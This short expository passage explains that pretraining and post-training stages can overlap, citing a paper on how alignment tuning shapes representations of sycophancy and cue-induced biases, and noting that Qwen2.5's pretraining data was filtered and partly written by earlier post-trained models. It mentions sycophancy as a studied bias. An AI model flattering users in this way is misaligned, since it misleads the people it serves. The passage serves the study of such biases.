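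The boundary between stages can be unclear. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. A bias in the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 could therefore have come from the post-training of an older model.
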